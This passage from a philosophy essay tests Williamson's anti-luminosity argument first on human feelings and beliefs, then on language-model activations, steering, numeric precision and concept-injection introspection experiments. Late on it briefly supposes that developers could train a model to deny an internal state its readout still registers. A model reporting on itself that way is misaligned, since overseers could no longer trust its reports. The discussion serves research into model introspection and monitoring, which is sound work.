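This requirement can be called confidence safety. It is stricter than the earlier one, which ruled out only false beliefs in similar cases. Suppose the woman's feeling of cold and her belief that she feels cold both end between c_k and c_{k+1}. In c_{k+1} she no longer believes that she feels cold, but she is still very close to believing it, even though it is false. So, by confidence safety, she does not know in c_k that she feels cold. The constitutive connection does not prevent this, because it concerns only outright belief.

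The argument also needs her confidence to change little from one case to the next. Berker considers this indisputable, given how the story describes her. Srinivasan shows that the argument needs only that she could easily have had similar confidence, which would follow if people tend to have similar confidence in similar situations. The dispute is therefore about confidence safety itself. Stewart Cohen pointed out that confidence safety follows from the ordinary safety requirement only if a slight change in confidence never makes the difference between believing and not believing, which is a sorites premise. Srinivasan agrees. She takes confidence safety to be Williamson's full statement of what reliability requires, which has to be plausible in its own right.

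Berker thinks that knowledge does not require confidence safety. He imagines a subject whose feeling of cold, measured in units he calls "freezons", falls from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls in step with the feeling, from 1 to 0. She feels cold when her feeling is above 30 freezons, and she believes something when her confidence in it is above 0.8. Her confidence reaches 0.8 just as her feeling reaches 30 freezons, so that morning she believes she feels cold exactly when she does. Yet confidence safety implies that she does not know she feels cold when her feeling is just above 30 freezons. Berker replies that her beliefs seem as reliable as they could possibly be. Ramachandran called this implication of confidence safety "daft", but according to Srinivasan he did not finally endorse the objection, because he thought such a subject was too unlike the woman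 in Williamson's story.

Berker adds that nobody judges instruments this way. If an engineer builds a light to turn red when a room gets too hot, its colour will take a moment to change. We would still call the light reliable, even though it was almost red just before the room reached the critical temperature.

### What ideal confidence would be

The freezon example assumes what Goldstein and Waxman call Calibration, the view that a subject's confidence that she feels cold should ideally match how cold she feels. They measure coldness from 0 (extremely hot) to 1 (extremely cold) and say that someone feels cold if her coldness is above a cut-off.

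They use this scale to illustrate Srinivasan's main complaint about Calibration. If the cut-off is 0.7, a calibrated subject whose coldness is 0.69 does not feel cold but is 0.69 confident that she does. Srinivasan gives the example of Henry, who watches empty glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is only a fifth full, it is plainly not half full, but Henry is 20 per cent confident that it is. When it is four-fifths full, he is only 80 per cent confident. Henry is a poor judge of how full the glasses are, even though his outright beliefs about them are always right.

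On Srinivasan's alternative, ideal confidence is 1 whenever the proposition is true and 0 whenever it is false. Goldstein and Waxman call this Vindication. A subject with this profile would satisfy confidence safety and always know when she felt cold. But her confidence would have to jump between 0 and 1 at the cut-off, and Srinivasan and Berker note that physical systems rarely behave that way. Srinivasan therefore doubts that human confidence has this profile.

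Berker replies that one can be reliable enough for knowledge without being perfect. If we smooth the ideal profile slightly, confidence falls very steeply at the cut-off but does not jump. It seems harsh to deny that a subject with this profile always knows when she feels cold. But if we divide the morning finely enough, we will find two neighbouring cases where her confidence is almost the same, though she feels cold in only one. Confidence safety therefore denies that she knows she feels cold in that case. Berker warns that a standard only a subject whose confidence jumps could meet leads to scepticism. Srinivasan answers that the standard denies knowledge only near the boundary, so even Henry sometimes knows that a glass is at least half full.

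The case of Henrietta is closer to what Berker needs. She watches full glasses drain and believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is. Her confidence stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, rises steeply to her belief threshold of 80 per cent at the halfway mark, and soon reaches 100. Srinivasan concedes that if Henrietta knows at the halfway mark that the glass is half empty, that is a problem for confidence safety. But a moment earlier she was 79 per cent confident that the glass was half empty when it was not. If she had been making several decisions that depended on it, she would probably have acted on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan thinks that this undermines Henrietta's claim to know.

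She considers a version of the well-known fake-barn story her strongest example. Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns, one behind the other. The front row is real, and she is 70 per cent confident that it is a row of barns, which is exactly her threshold for belief. The back row is fake, and she is 69 per cent confident that it is a row of barns too. It seems odd to say that Mirra knows the front row is real, but part of the oddness may come from her low confidence in the front row, which would remain if the fakes were removed. The example would be better evidence for confidence safety if Mirra clearly knew the front row was real when there were no fakes behind it.

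### An argument that needs no safety premise

Goldstein and Waxman consider the possibility that knowledge fails near the boundary because confidence there is too low. They reject Calibration and Vindication, and they reject confidence safety as a general principle, but they argue that luminosity fails anyway.

They start with a theory of what confidence is. One glass is more fragile than another if it has a higher chance of shattering across nearby situations. Similarly, they say, someone is more confident of a proposition if she has a higher chance of relying on it across nearby cases. In symbols,

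C(p) = Ch(R_p | N),

where p is the proposition, R_p is the claim that she relies on p, N is the set of nearby cases, and Ch gives objective chances. She is confident outright if C(p) exceeds some threshold.

They then ask how confident in p an ideally reliable subject would be. Such a subject would rely on p in a nearby case if and only if p is true in that case. One practical reason is that, if relying on p means doing whatever would be best given p, people get the best results by relying on truths and avoiding falsehoods. An ideal subject's confidence in p therefore equals the chance that p is true across nearby cases.

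It may therefore be ideal for the subject whose coldness is 0.69 to have some confidence that she feels cold, because she does feel cold in some nearby cases, and those are the cases in which she relies on that proposition. Srinivasan assumes that a subject with substantial confidence in a falsehood will tend to act on it when it is false. Goldstein and Waxman point out that she need not, since the proposition may be true in every nearby case in which she relies on it.

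To calculate ideal confidence, let i be the subject's degree of coldness and c the cut-off for feeling cold. Nearby cases are those in which her coldness is within a distance d of i, and every degree of coldness has the same chance. If all the nearby cases are above the cut-off, her ideal confidence is 1, and if they are all below it, her ideal confidence is 0. In between, it is the share of nearby cases that are above the cut-off:

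C(i) = (i + d − c) / 2d.

If the cut-off is 0.7 and the distance is 0.1, then at a coldness of 0.72 the nearby cases run from 0.62 to 0.82. She feels cold in those between 0.70 and 0.82, which cover 0.12 of the 0.20 range, so her ideal confidence is 0.6. The table compares this with the other two views.

| Degree of coldness | Feels cold? | Calibration | Vindication | Chance of feeling cold nearby |
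|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | No | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.69 | No | 0.69 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.72 | Yes | 0.72 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The last premise is that knowledge requires outright confidence. Suppose the threshold for outright confidence is also 0.7. The ideal subject's confidence exceeds 0.7 only when (i + 0.1 − 0.7) / 0.2 > 0.7, or i > 0.74. When i is between 0.70 and 0.74, she feels cold but is not confident enough to know it. So luminosity fails even for an ideally reliable subject, and no step of the argument assumes that knowledge must be safe. Goldstein and Waxman add a principle that an ideally reliable subject knows any truth of which she is outright confident. They use it to show that she *does* know she feels cold when i is above 0.74, but the case against luminosity does not need it.

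If the confidence threshold is l, knowledge begins only above

c + d(2l − 1),

so the gap between feeling cold and knowing it has a width of d(2l − 1). The gap exists as long as d is more than zero and knowledge requires confidence above one half. A subject who only just feels cold has about as many warm cases near her as cold ones, so her confidence is about one half.

### Assumptions behind the model

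In the main text of their paper, Goldstein and Waxman make the simplifying assumptions that every degree of coldness is equally likely, that nearness is symmetric, so cases slightly warmer and slightly colder than the actual one are equally near, and that the cut-off for feeling cold is the same number as the threshold for outright confidence. In an appendix, they drop the first assumption and let the two thresholds differ, but they keep symmetric nearness.

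Without the simplifications, luminosity holds for an ideal subject only if, whenever she feels cold, the chance of feeling cold across nearby cases is above the confidence threshold. Goldstein and Waxman see no reason to expect this requirement to be met. It could be met for one condition. Suppose that colder cases near the cut-off are four times as likely as warmer ones. A subject who only just feels cold would then be about 0.8 confident that she does, which is enough. But a subject who only just fails to feel cold would be only about 0.2 confident that she doesn't, so *not* feeling cold would fail to be luminous. Unless the chances jump at the cut-off, no weighting can make both conditions luminous for an ideal subject.

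The model also shows why Goldstein and Waxman distrust confidence safety. With equal chances and a threshold of 0.7, an ideal subject has a confidence of at most 0.5 when she does not feel cold and more than 0.7 when she knows that she does. Confidence safety holds if two levels of confidence count as almost equal when they differ by less than 0.1, but it fails if the cutoff is 0.3. Goldstein and Waxman find it incredible that the numbers would make confidence safety hold for every mental state that can change gradually. The ordinary safety requirement does hold in the model, because an ideal subject is never outright confident of a falsehood.

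A defender of luminosity might reply that the subject at 0.72 is still *in a position* to know that she feels cold, because she could raise her confidence on the evidence she already has. Goldstein and Waxman admit that their theory does not immediately rule this out. But if she raised her confidence, she would rely on the proposition in some nearby cases where it is false. They find it hard to accept that she would gain knowledge by becoming less reliable.

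The premise that knowledge requires confidence is easier to accept if confidence is a feeling of conviction than if it is a chance of relying on a proposition. Goldstein and Waxman, who use the second notion, support the premise by showing what else that notion can explain. Suppose a friend has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. She would happily give it to a guest with no allergies, but she gives her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, a tuna sandwich instead. Many philosophers think that she knows what is in the sandwich in the first situation but not in the second, although her evidence is the same. On Goldstein and Waxman's view, the higher stakes make her less likely to rely on what her friend told her, so she no longer has the confidence that knowledge requires.

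In Goldstein and Waxman's model, the ideal subject relies on feeling cold in exactly the nearby cases in which she feels cold, so her feeling and her reliance are tied as closely as anyone defending a constitutive connection could want. She still doesn't know that she feels cold at 0.72, because the feeling could easily have been absent. A defender of luminosity can object that someone who would stop relying on a proposition the moment it became false seems to be a clear example of someone who knows it. Goldstein and Waxman face a similar worry about an omniscient being, who on their view should be less than fully confident of any truth that could easily have been false. They do not consider this a serious problem, but for those who do, they offer a different notion of nearness for such a being, on which each possible world is near only to itself.

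The same move would save luminosity if it were available for feelings. If no warm case were near a cold one, d would be zero at the boundary and the gap would close. But Goldstein and Waxman count cases as near when the subject cannot tell them apart, so the defender would have to claim that a careful subject can always tell the last cold feeling from the first one that is not cold. Their argument needs no safety premise, but it still depends on limits to how finely people can tell their own feelings apart.

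### Making self-knowledge a special case

Srinivasan mentions a more radical defence, that feeling cold may just be believing, after deliberation, that one feels cold, with no underlying feeling for the belief to track. Glasses and barns would then be poor comparisons, because they exist independently of anyone's beliefs about them. One could accept confidence safety for knowledge of the outside world and reject it for knowledge of one's own feelings.

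This defence does not fit well with the freezon example, in which the feeling has its own intensity and confidence follows it. A defender of luminosity who measures how well confidence matches coldness has already granted that the two are separate.

Srinivasan connects the defence with a view that descends from Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which self-knowledge is "no cognitive achievement". On this view, it is part of the concept of a feeling, or of the rules for talking about feelings, that people are in a position to know what they feel. They do not have to find it out, so the usual requirement of reliability does not apply. Williamson thinks all genuine knowledge is an achievement. Srinivasan suspects the disagreement is partly about words, and that these defenders of luminosity have conceded Williamson's main point. They keep luminosity by changing what counts as knowledge. This is a serious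 drawback for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a subject's reports, because a report that is authoritative by convention need not be evidence of anything beyond itself.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

De Rizzo argues that a constitutive connection may still protect the luminosity of belief, even if it can't protect that of feelings. The question is then whether anyone who believes she feels cold is in a position to know that she believes it.

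De Rizzo starts from the view that belief consists in having enough confidence. He then draws on several accounts of how people know what they believe. Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she believes something normally considers whether it is true, rather than inspecting her own mind. Sydney Shoemaker held that a belief and the belief that one has it share part of their basis in the brain. Crispin Wright once proposed that, in favourable conditions, what people believe depends on what they take themselves to believe. The accounts differ widely, but De Rizzo finds in all of them a necessary link between a belief and the belief that one has it.

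Applied to confidence, the link could take two forms. In the first, someone is fully confident that she believes a proposition whenever her confidence in it reaches the threshold for belief, and otherwise has no confidence that she believes it. De Rizzo gives the example of an observer who sees a man approaching an Oxford window from a distance. The observer's evidence about who the man is improves gradually, until it suddenly strikes the observer that the man is Timothy Williamson. At that moment, the observer's confidence that he *believes* the man is Williamson jumps from 0 to 1. There is then no neighbouring case in which the observer is almost as confident of a falsehood, so Williamson's argument cannot move from one case to the next.

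A jump that would be very hard to believe for feelings may be less so for beliefs about beliefs, if these depend on whether confidence has crossed a threshold. But De Rizzo says the change need only be steep enough to leave no case in between, not strictly discontinuous. As Berker points out about his own rounded-off profile, one can always divide the morning more finely. If the change is continuous, a fine enough division will contain cases in between, and confidence safety will apply to them. There is another difficulty if Goldstein and Waxman are right about what confidence is. A subject who only just believes that she feels cold would have stopped believing it in many nearby cases. To be fully confident that she believes it, she would have to rely on having that belief even in the cases where she lacks it.

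In the second form of the link, confidence that one believes a proposition always equals confidence in the proposition itself, which is Calibration again, applied to beliefs. De Rizzo defends it with the example of a thermometer in a slowly warming liquid and a second device that displays the thermometer's reading. A moment after the display shows a reading, the thermometer's reading has risen. The display is still reliable, because it would have shown any other reading just as accurately. De Rizzo concludes that a safety requirement on confidence is pointless when a subject tracks its object this well.

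The example satisfies confidence safety, because the display is fully committed to one reading and then fully committed to the next, and so never comes close to giving a false one. De Rizzo acknowledges in a note that nothing in the device obviously corresponds to partial confidence, and that the example could fit either form of the link. To challenge confidence safety, he would need a device that was 69 per cent committed to a false reading and 70 per cent committed to a true one a moment later. The question of whether anything corresponds to partial confidence also arises for a circuit in a language model that reads the model's own state.

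De Rizzo does not claim to have shown that people fit either pattern. He cites psychological research in which people who are better at telling visual stimuli apart are also better at judging whether their answers were right. This supports his view indirectly if success at the task reflects confidence in what one sees, and if judging one's answer reflects an attitude to one's own belief. He accepts that a correlation in such experiments cannot establish a necessary link.

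His case for brightness, which requires only being in a position to *believe* that one is in the condition, is stronger. Either form of the link would guarantee that belief is bright. Someone who believes a proposition has confidence in it above the threshold, so her confidence that she believes it is either 1 or just as high, and she therefore believes that she believes it. Confidence safety doesn't undermine this argument, because it is a requirement on knowledge, not belief.

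De Rizzo also shows that one of Williamson's arguments about knowledge does not carry over to belief. In that argument, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall and reasons, an inch at a time, to the conclusion that it is not 666 inches tall. If each step preserves knowledge, he ends up knowing something false, which is impossible. No such contradiction arises if each step preserves only belief, because beliefs can be false. De Rizzo grants, though, that brightness without luminosity would be less valuable than many philosophers have hoped, because it would not explain why people seem to have authority about what they believe.

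## Running the argument on a model's activations

Philosophers debating Williamson's argument keep returning to quantities that nobody can measure in a person, such as how cold the woman feels at a given millisecond and how easily she could have gone on believing that she feels cold. Researchers can both measure and set the corresponding quantities in a language model. Williamson, Berker and Srinivasan wrote about people, so running the argument on a model extends their premises beyond what they claim.

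### Lowering a projection step by step

Choose a layer of a model and a vector v that stands for a concept, such as aquariums, and let u be v divided by its length. The projection of an activation a on this direction is a·u. A researcher can give the projection any value t, and leave the rest of the activation alone, by replacing a with

a + (t − a·u)u.

The projection starts at 1, in units that make 1 a strong activation, and falls to 0 in steps of 0.01, giving 101 cases. The condition is that the projection exceeds 0.705, so it holds at 0.71 and fails at 0.70. This boundary is exact, so the argument does not depend on vagueness.

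In each case the prompt asks the model whether the condition holds. Some later part of the network, the readout, turns the projection x into a degree of confidence that it does. Suppose that confidence follows a logistic curve:

C(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x − 0.705))).

The curve is S-shaped and equals one half at the cut-off. The number g, called the gain, sets how steeply it rises there.

There is some support for the shape of the curve above. When a model has only two possible answers, the output probabilities are a logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores, as Fu, Martínez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). If that difference rises linearly with the projection, the probability of "yes" follows the curve. Experiments on steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept's vector to a model's activations, suggest that scores often behave this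 way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), models' tendency to match a persona rose along an S-shaped curve as the added vector grew. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result in a simplified model, where steering multiplies each token's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with steering strength.

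Both results concern how steering changes a model's behaviour, not how well the model judges its own state. They also give no reason to expect the curve's midpoint to fall exactly on a researcher's chosen cut-off. Placing it there is a concession to the defender of luminosity, because no smooth readout could be better placed.

Confidence here still means how much the model relies on the condition holding when it reasons. If a program samples the model's answer from the output probabilities, and the model then reasons from that answer, the probability of "yes" is the chance that the model will rely on the condition holding. The table gives the model's confidence on each side of the cut-off.

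| Gain | Step | Last case in which the condition holds | First case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.525, at 0.71 | 0.475, at 0.70 |
| 2000 | 0.01 | 0.99995, at 0.71 | 0.00005, at 0.70 |
| 2000 | 0.0001 | 0.550, at 0.7051 | 0.500, at 0.7050 |

With a gain of 20, the model is almost as confident at 0.70, where the condition fails, as at 0.71, where it holds. Confidence safety requires that a subject not be almost as confident of a falsehood in a similar case, so by that requirement the model does not know at 0.71 that the condition holds. A more confident readout does not help, though a defender might propose one on the grounds that 0.525 is too little confidence for knowledge anyway. If we move the midpoint of the curve down to 0.6, confidence is 0.90 at 0.71 but still 0.88 at 0.70, where the condition fails.

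With a gain of 2000, the model knows that the condition holds at 0.71, since its confidence is almost 1 there and almost 0 in the next case. It still knows this when the steps are smaller, but the series then includes a new case, 0.7051, which is enough to refute luminosity. The condition holds at 0.7051, but the model is only slightly more confident there than at 0.7050, where the condition fails.

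Raising the gain narrows the band in which knowledge fails but never eliminates it. Suppose two levels of confidence count as close when they differ by less than 0.1. Confidence safety then rules out knowledge from 0.705 to about 0.725 when the gain is 20, and from 0.705 to about 0.7052 when the gain is 2000.

### Why small steps cannot produce large jumps

The same thing happens with any smooth readout. A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if its output never changes more than L times as fast as its input:

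|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y.

A step of size s can then change confidence by at most Ls, so steps no larger than ε/L keep neighbouring levels of confidence within a small amount ε of each other. A logistic curve with gain g is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is g/4. A gain of 20 therefore gives L = 5, and a step of 0.01 changes confidence by at most 0.05. A gain of 2000 gives L = 500, and the step must be no larger than 0.0001 to guarantee the same limit.

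This reasoning covers a real transformer only if its parts have Lipschitz bounds. Multiplication by a matrix has one, equal to the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In practice, transformers limit the size of these inputs by rescaling activations before attention uses them. For inputs of limited size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. It also reports slower growth, in proportion to the fourth root, measured on ordinary text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2.

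Bounds for separate layers multiply, so the guarantee for a whole network can be far too weak to use. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting this bound. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4 per cent of an unconstrained model, the bound had to rise to 10^264. A step small enough to satisfy that bound would be far smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 0.7 in any format that models use. Newhouse and colleagues add that their network's activations stayed far from the worst case the bound allows.

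The useful quantity is therefore the readout's steepness near the cut-off, which can vary a great deal within one network. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect a model's output, separated by borders where the output is highly sensitive. The regions were more sharply defined in larger models and after more training, and they seemed to follow differences in meaning. At such a border, a model resembles the readout with a gain of 2000. A defender of luminosity would still need the border to coincide with the boundary of the condition. If the border lay at 0.69, the model would be confident at 0.70 that the condition held.

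### A cut-off that wobbles

A readout can also fail in a way that doesn't involve partial confidence. Suppose it always answers "yes" when the projection is above its cut-off and "no" otherwise, but the cut-off varies slightly from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.705 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

At 0.71 the projection is half a standard deviation above the average cut-off, so the readout gives "yes" about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent at 0.70. False answers fall below 1 per cent only when the projection is below about 0.682.

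This puts numbers on Srinivasan's dispositional premise, that believers are disposed to believe the same things in very similar situations. A model that answers "yes" at 0.71 would also have answered "yes" at 0.70 almost a third of the time, and that answer would have been false. The belief at 0.71 could therefore easily have been false. It fails the ordinary safety requirement on outright belief, so the argument does not need confidence safety here.

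Vanrie's objection left open how easily the woman on the cold morning could have kept her belief a moment too long. For the readout, the amount of variation determines how easily a false "yes" could occur. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the chance of a false "yes" at 0.70 would be about three in ten million, and the belief at 0.71 would be safe for any practical purpose. Unsafe beliefs would then occur closer to the cut-off, at distances comparable to 0.001.

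### Precision and rounding

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a machine has a smallest step, even if, as Berker observed, one can always divide the morning more finely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats. BF16, which many systems use to run models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading digit, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. The gap is about 0.0005 in FP16 and 0.00000006 in FP32.

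If a network stored the projection as a single BF16 number, the two values on either side of the cut-off would be about 0.7070 and 0.7031. A readout with a gain of 2000 would have a confidence of 0.98 at the first and 0.02 at the second. BF16 has no values between these two, so a finer series could not narrow the gap, and the defender of luminosity would have a smooth confidence curve that in practice jumps.

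However, networks do not store projections this way. The projection is a sum over all the components of the activation, and a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them. Suppose the activation points along u and all the components of u are equal. Each component of the activation is then about 0.011, where BF16 numbers are 1/16,384 apart. Moving one component to the next available number changes the projection by about a millionth. Changes that small can easily be combined into steps of 0.0001. A readout would need a gain of around ten million to jump across a single one of these smaller changes.

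A readout could instead compute the sum and then round it. But rounding to BF16 would turn 0.70505 into 0.7031, so the readout would give "no" even though the condition holds. Rounding the evidence removes the cases in which the readout gives an uncertain answer, but it makes the readout wrong in a narrow band from 0.705 to about 0.70508.

Rounding also produces some of the wobble. Because a computer rounds after each addition, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on what else it is doing. Yuan and colleagues ran models under greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token and should therefore give the same text every time. They varied the type and number of processors and the number of prompts processed together. One 7-billion-parameter model's outputs on a set of mathematics problems diverged on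 over 90 per cent of examples in BF16 and on 2.2 per cent in FP32.

In one of their examples, two runs on the same question diverged at a point where one gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The difference between the two words' scores had shifted by about 0.125. In the series of activations, a readout with a gain of 20 scores "yes" only 0.1 higher than "no" at 0.71. A shift of 0.125 towards "no" would therefore change its answer, and is equivalent to moving the cut-off by about 0.006. Divergences are atypical and most shifts are smaller, but rounding alone can evidently produce shifts on the scale of the steps in the series.

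The variation between runs also matters most near the boundary. Fu and colleagues ran four models 50 times on each prompt, alongside varying sets of other prompts. About nine in ten token probabilities had a range below 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, but probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied considerably. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities shrinks the variation near 0 and 1 and passes it on in the middle. A smooth readout centred on the cut-off is in that middle range exactly when the condition only just holds.

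### Would a deterministic model escape?

Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation users see to software whose order of operations depends on how many requests a server is handling together. Software written to keep that order fixed produces outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs.

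Safety concerns everything that could easily have happened, including other inputs the model could easily have received. A defender of luminosity therefore can't show that the model could not easily have answered differently just by pointing out that such software always gives the same output for the same input. A machine that draws lottery balls may also be deterministic, but a pessimist who bought a losing ticket still did not know that it would lose.

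Even a deterministic system has two sources of nearby cases, sampling and wording. Fixing the random seed makes the draw of tokens repeatable, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary. With a gain of 20, a model that samples its answer at 0.70 gives a false "yes" for 47.5 per cent of seeds. The wording is arbitrary too, since a user who asked whether the model was thinking about aquariums could as easily have asked whether aquariums were on its mind. Rewording the question would change activations throughout the network and might move the effective cut-off of the readout. If rewordings moved it by about 0.01 in either direction, they would produce the same false answers as random noise.

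If the same part of the network reads the same direction for a question and its reworded version, the two answers seem to have as similar a basis as two judgments someone makes about a tree from slightly different spots. This would answer the objection that the reworded question's answer rests on a different basis and so should not count.

Determinism also doesn't help put a cut-off in the right place. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of how outputs change with the number format, cautions that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". A deterministic readout with its cut-off at 0.69 gives a false "yes" at 0.70 every time.

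### An exact comparator

Now suppose engineers add a circuit that computes the projection exactly and compares it with 0.705. The circuit sets a flag to 1 if the projection is higher and to 0 otherwise, and later layers rely on the condition holding if and only if the flag is 1. Digital computers do this kind of comparison routinely. It also makes the rest of the task easy, because it turns a difference of 0.01 in the projection into a difference of 1 in the flag. Even a readout with a gain of 20, centred on a flag value of 0.5, would answer with a confidence of 0.99995.

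The comparator satisfies every safety requirement considered so far. It never sets the flag when the condition fails, so no similar case contains a false belief. Its confidence jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, so no similar case contains near-confidence in a falsehood. The dispositional premise is false of the comparator because it has no tendency to set the flag at 0.70. Smaller steps do not change any of this. If lack of safety is the only threat to knowledge here, a model with this circuit is in a position to know that its projection exceeds 0.705 whenever it does, as long as the circuit works.

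Goldstein and Waxman measure confidence differently, as the chance that a subject relies on a proposition across nearby cases. Suppose cases are nearby when their projections differ by less than 0.1. At 0.71, the nearby cases run from 0.61 to 0.81, and the condition holds in those above 0.705. The model relies on the condition in those cases, which cover 0.105 of the 0.20 range, so its confidence is 0.525. If knowledge requires a confidence above 0.7, the model does not know that the condition holds until the projection passes 0.745. Luminosity therefore fails between 0.705 and 0.745, where the condition holds without the model knowing it, even though the comparator makes no mistakes there.

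The verdict depends on what makes a case nearby. Goldstein and Waxman explain nearness by what the subject cannot tell apart. If the flag is the model's only information about the projection, the model can tell 0.71 from 0.70, because the flag differs, but not from 0.95, because the flag is 1 for both. The cases near 0.71 are then all the cases above the cut-off and none below it. The condition holds in all of them, the model's confidence is 1, and Goldstein and Waxman's argument no longer shows a failure. They assume a symmetrical range of nearby cases for feelings of cold, but that range does not suit a subject that can discriminate perfectly at one point and nowhere else.

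Anyone using the flag to monitor the model would care whether it is ever wrong. That is a reason to prefer the answer from safety here, and to read 0.525 as a measure of how easily the model's state could have changed, rather than how much to trust its report.

The comparator gives luminosity only limited support. It belongs with the merely possible creatures that Srinivasan sets aside, and the possibility of such a circuit does not show that training produces one. The components of an ordinary transformer change smoothly, apart from rounding, and the closest thing to a comparator that researchers have found in them may be the borders that Janiak and colleagues describe. An engineer also has to choose a direction and a threshold in advance. A looser condition, such as that the model is representing aquariums, has no threshold of its own, so a flag set at 0.705 would indicate only whether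 the engineer's substitute for that condition holds.

### Which states later computation can reach

A circuit cannot report on an activation that never reaches it. Information in a transformer passes up from layer to layer at each token, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones within a layer. In models that generate text, attention never carries information back to earlier tokens, because it is "masked", which Castin and colleagues define as position *i* drawing only on positions 1 to *i*. The only other route is the generated text, which the model processes from the first layer upwards.

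An activation that leaves layer 20 of a 32-layer model can influence layers 21 to 32, both at the same token and, through attention, at later tokens. It can influence layers 1 to 20 only through the text the model goes on to write. An activation at the last layer has no layers above it, so it can influence later computation only through the next token the model writes.

A token carries very little of the information in the activation that produced it. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) note in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* that infinitely many internal states could have produced any given word. Final activations with projections of 0.71 and 0.70 would usually lead to the same token, and later computation could not directly distinguish them. A condition on the last layer is therefore a poor candidate for luminosity, even without a gradual series of cases.

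Liu and colleagues prove that if every step is deterministic and no part of the prompt is hidden, the text eventually determines the model's state. A later pass through the model still has access to the text, so in principle it has all the information it needs to work out an earlier activation indirectly. But to work out a final activation, the model would have to reproduce its own 32 layers of computation within the layers and written steps available to it. This method also fails in experiments that inject concepts, because the text does not determine the vector that the experimenter added.

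Even when a model has a usable route to a state, the state may fade before anything uses it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept's vector to the tokens of one sentence out of five at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, and traced the effect. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which separately set how much to draw on each earlier token. At layer 3, attention from the final token increased most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads. In layers 20 to 31, the heads picked out the altered sentence only 37 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent by chance.

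Turning this signal into an answer took longer. Hahami and colleagues read off which sentence the model would have named after each layer, and the answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the trace of the added vector shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They conclude that adding a vector at layer 20 leaves too few layers to convert it into an answer. They tested one small model with an artificial disturbance, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other cases.

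Fading widens the margin for error. Suppose the projection shrinks to a tenth of its size before it reaches the readout, while the readout's own noise stays the same. A step of 0.01 at the original layer is then a step of 0.001 at the readout, so a noise standard deviation that was equivalent to 0.01 at the original layer is now equivalent to 0.1. The chance of "yes" is then about 52 per cent at 0.71 and 48 per cent at 0.70, compared with 69 and 31 per cent before.

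A luminous state must also be knowable while it lasts. If a state lasts for only one token, only the higher layers at that token can register it in time. A state that the model maintains over a whole sentence is a better candidate for luminosity, because attention can carry information about its earlier stages to the tokens where the model answers.

### Measuring the dispositional premise

Researchers can test whether Srinivasan's dispositional premise is true of a model. They would first have to teach the model the condition, since models have no word for a projection above 0.705. They could then set the projection just below the cut-off, ask the question many times with different wordings, seeds and server loads, and count how often the model wrongly answers "yes". Repeating this at several distances from the cut-off would show how wide the margin for error is.

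Researchers using the count would still have to decide which wordings are similar enough to include and how many false answers are too many. The count could also miss a disposition that another part of the model suppresses. Srinivasan mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. A person looking at it may keep a disposition to believe that the lines differ, even though knowing about the illusion prevents the belief. Similarly, developers could train a model to deny that it is thinking about aquariums while its readout still leaned towards "yes". Researchers would need to examine the readout as well as the answers.

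If the share of false answers just below the cut-off were similar to the wobbling readout's 31 per cent, the anti-luminosity argument would apply to that condition in that model. If the share stayed at zero however close to the cut-off the researchers measured, as it would with a comparator, Srinivasan's version would not apply. The researchers would have to repeat the measurement for each condition, since the answer could differ between directions and between layers of the same model.

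## How well models detect and grade their own internal states in experiments

Experiments so far have been coarser than that measurement. In most of them, researchers add a vector or random noise to a model's activations and then ask the model what it noticed. Because the researchers know what they added, they can score the answers.

### Concept injection

Lindsey calls the technique of adding a concept's vector to a model's activations "concept injection". The main experiment tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models with vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the right concept.

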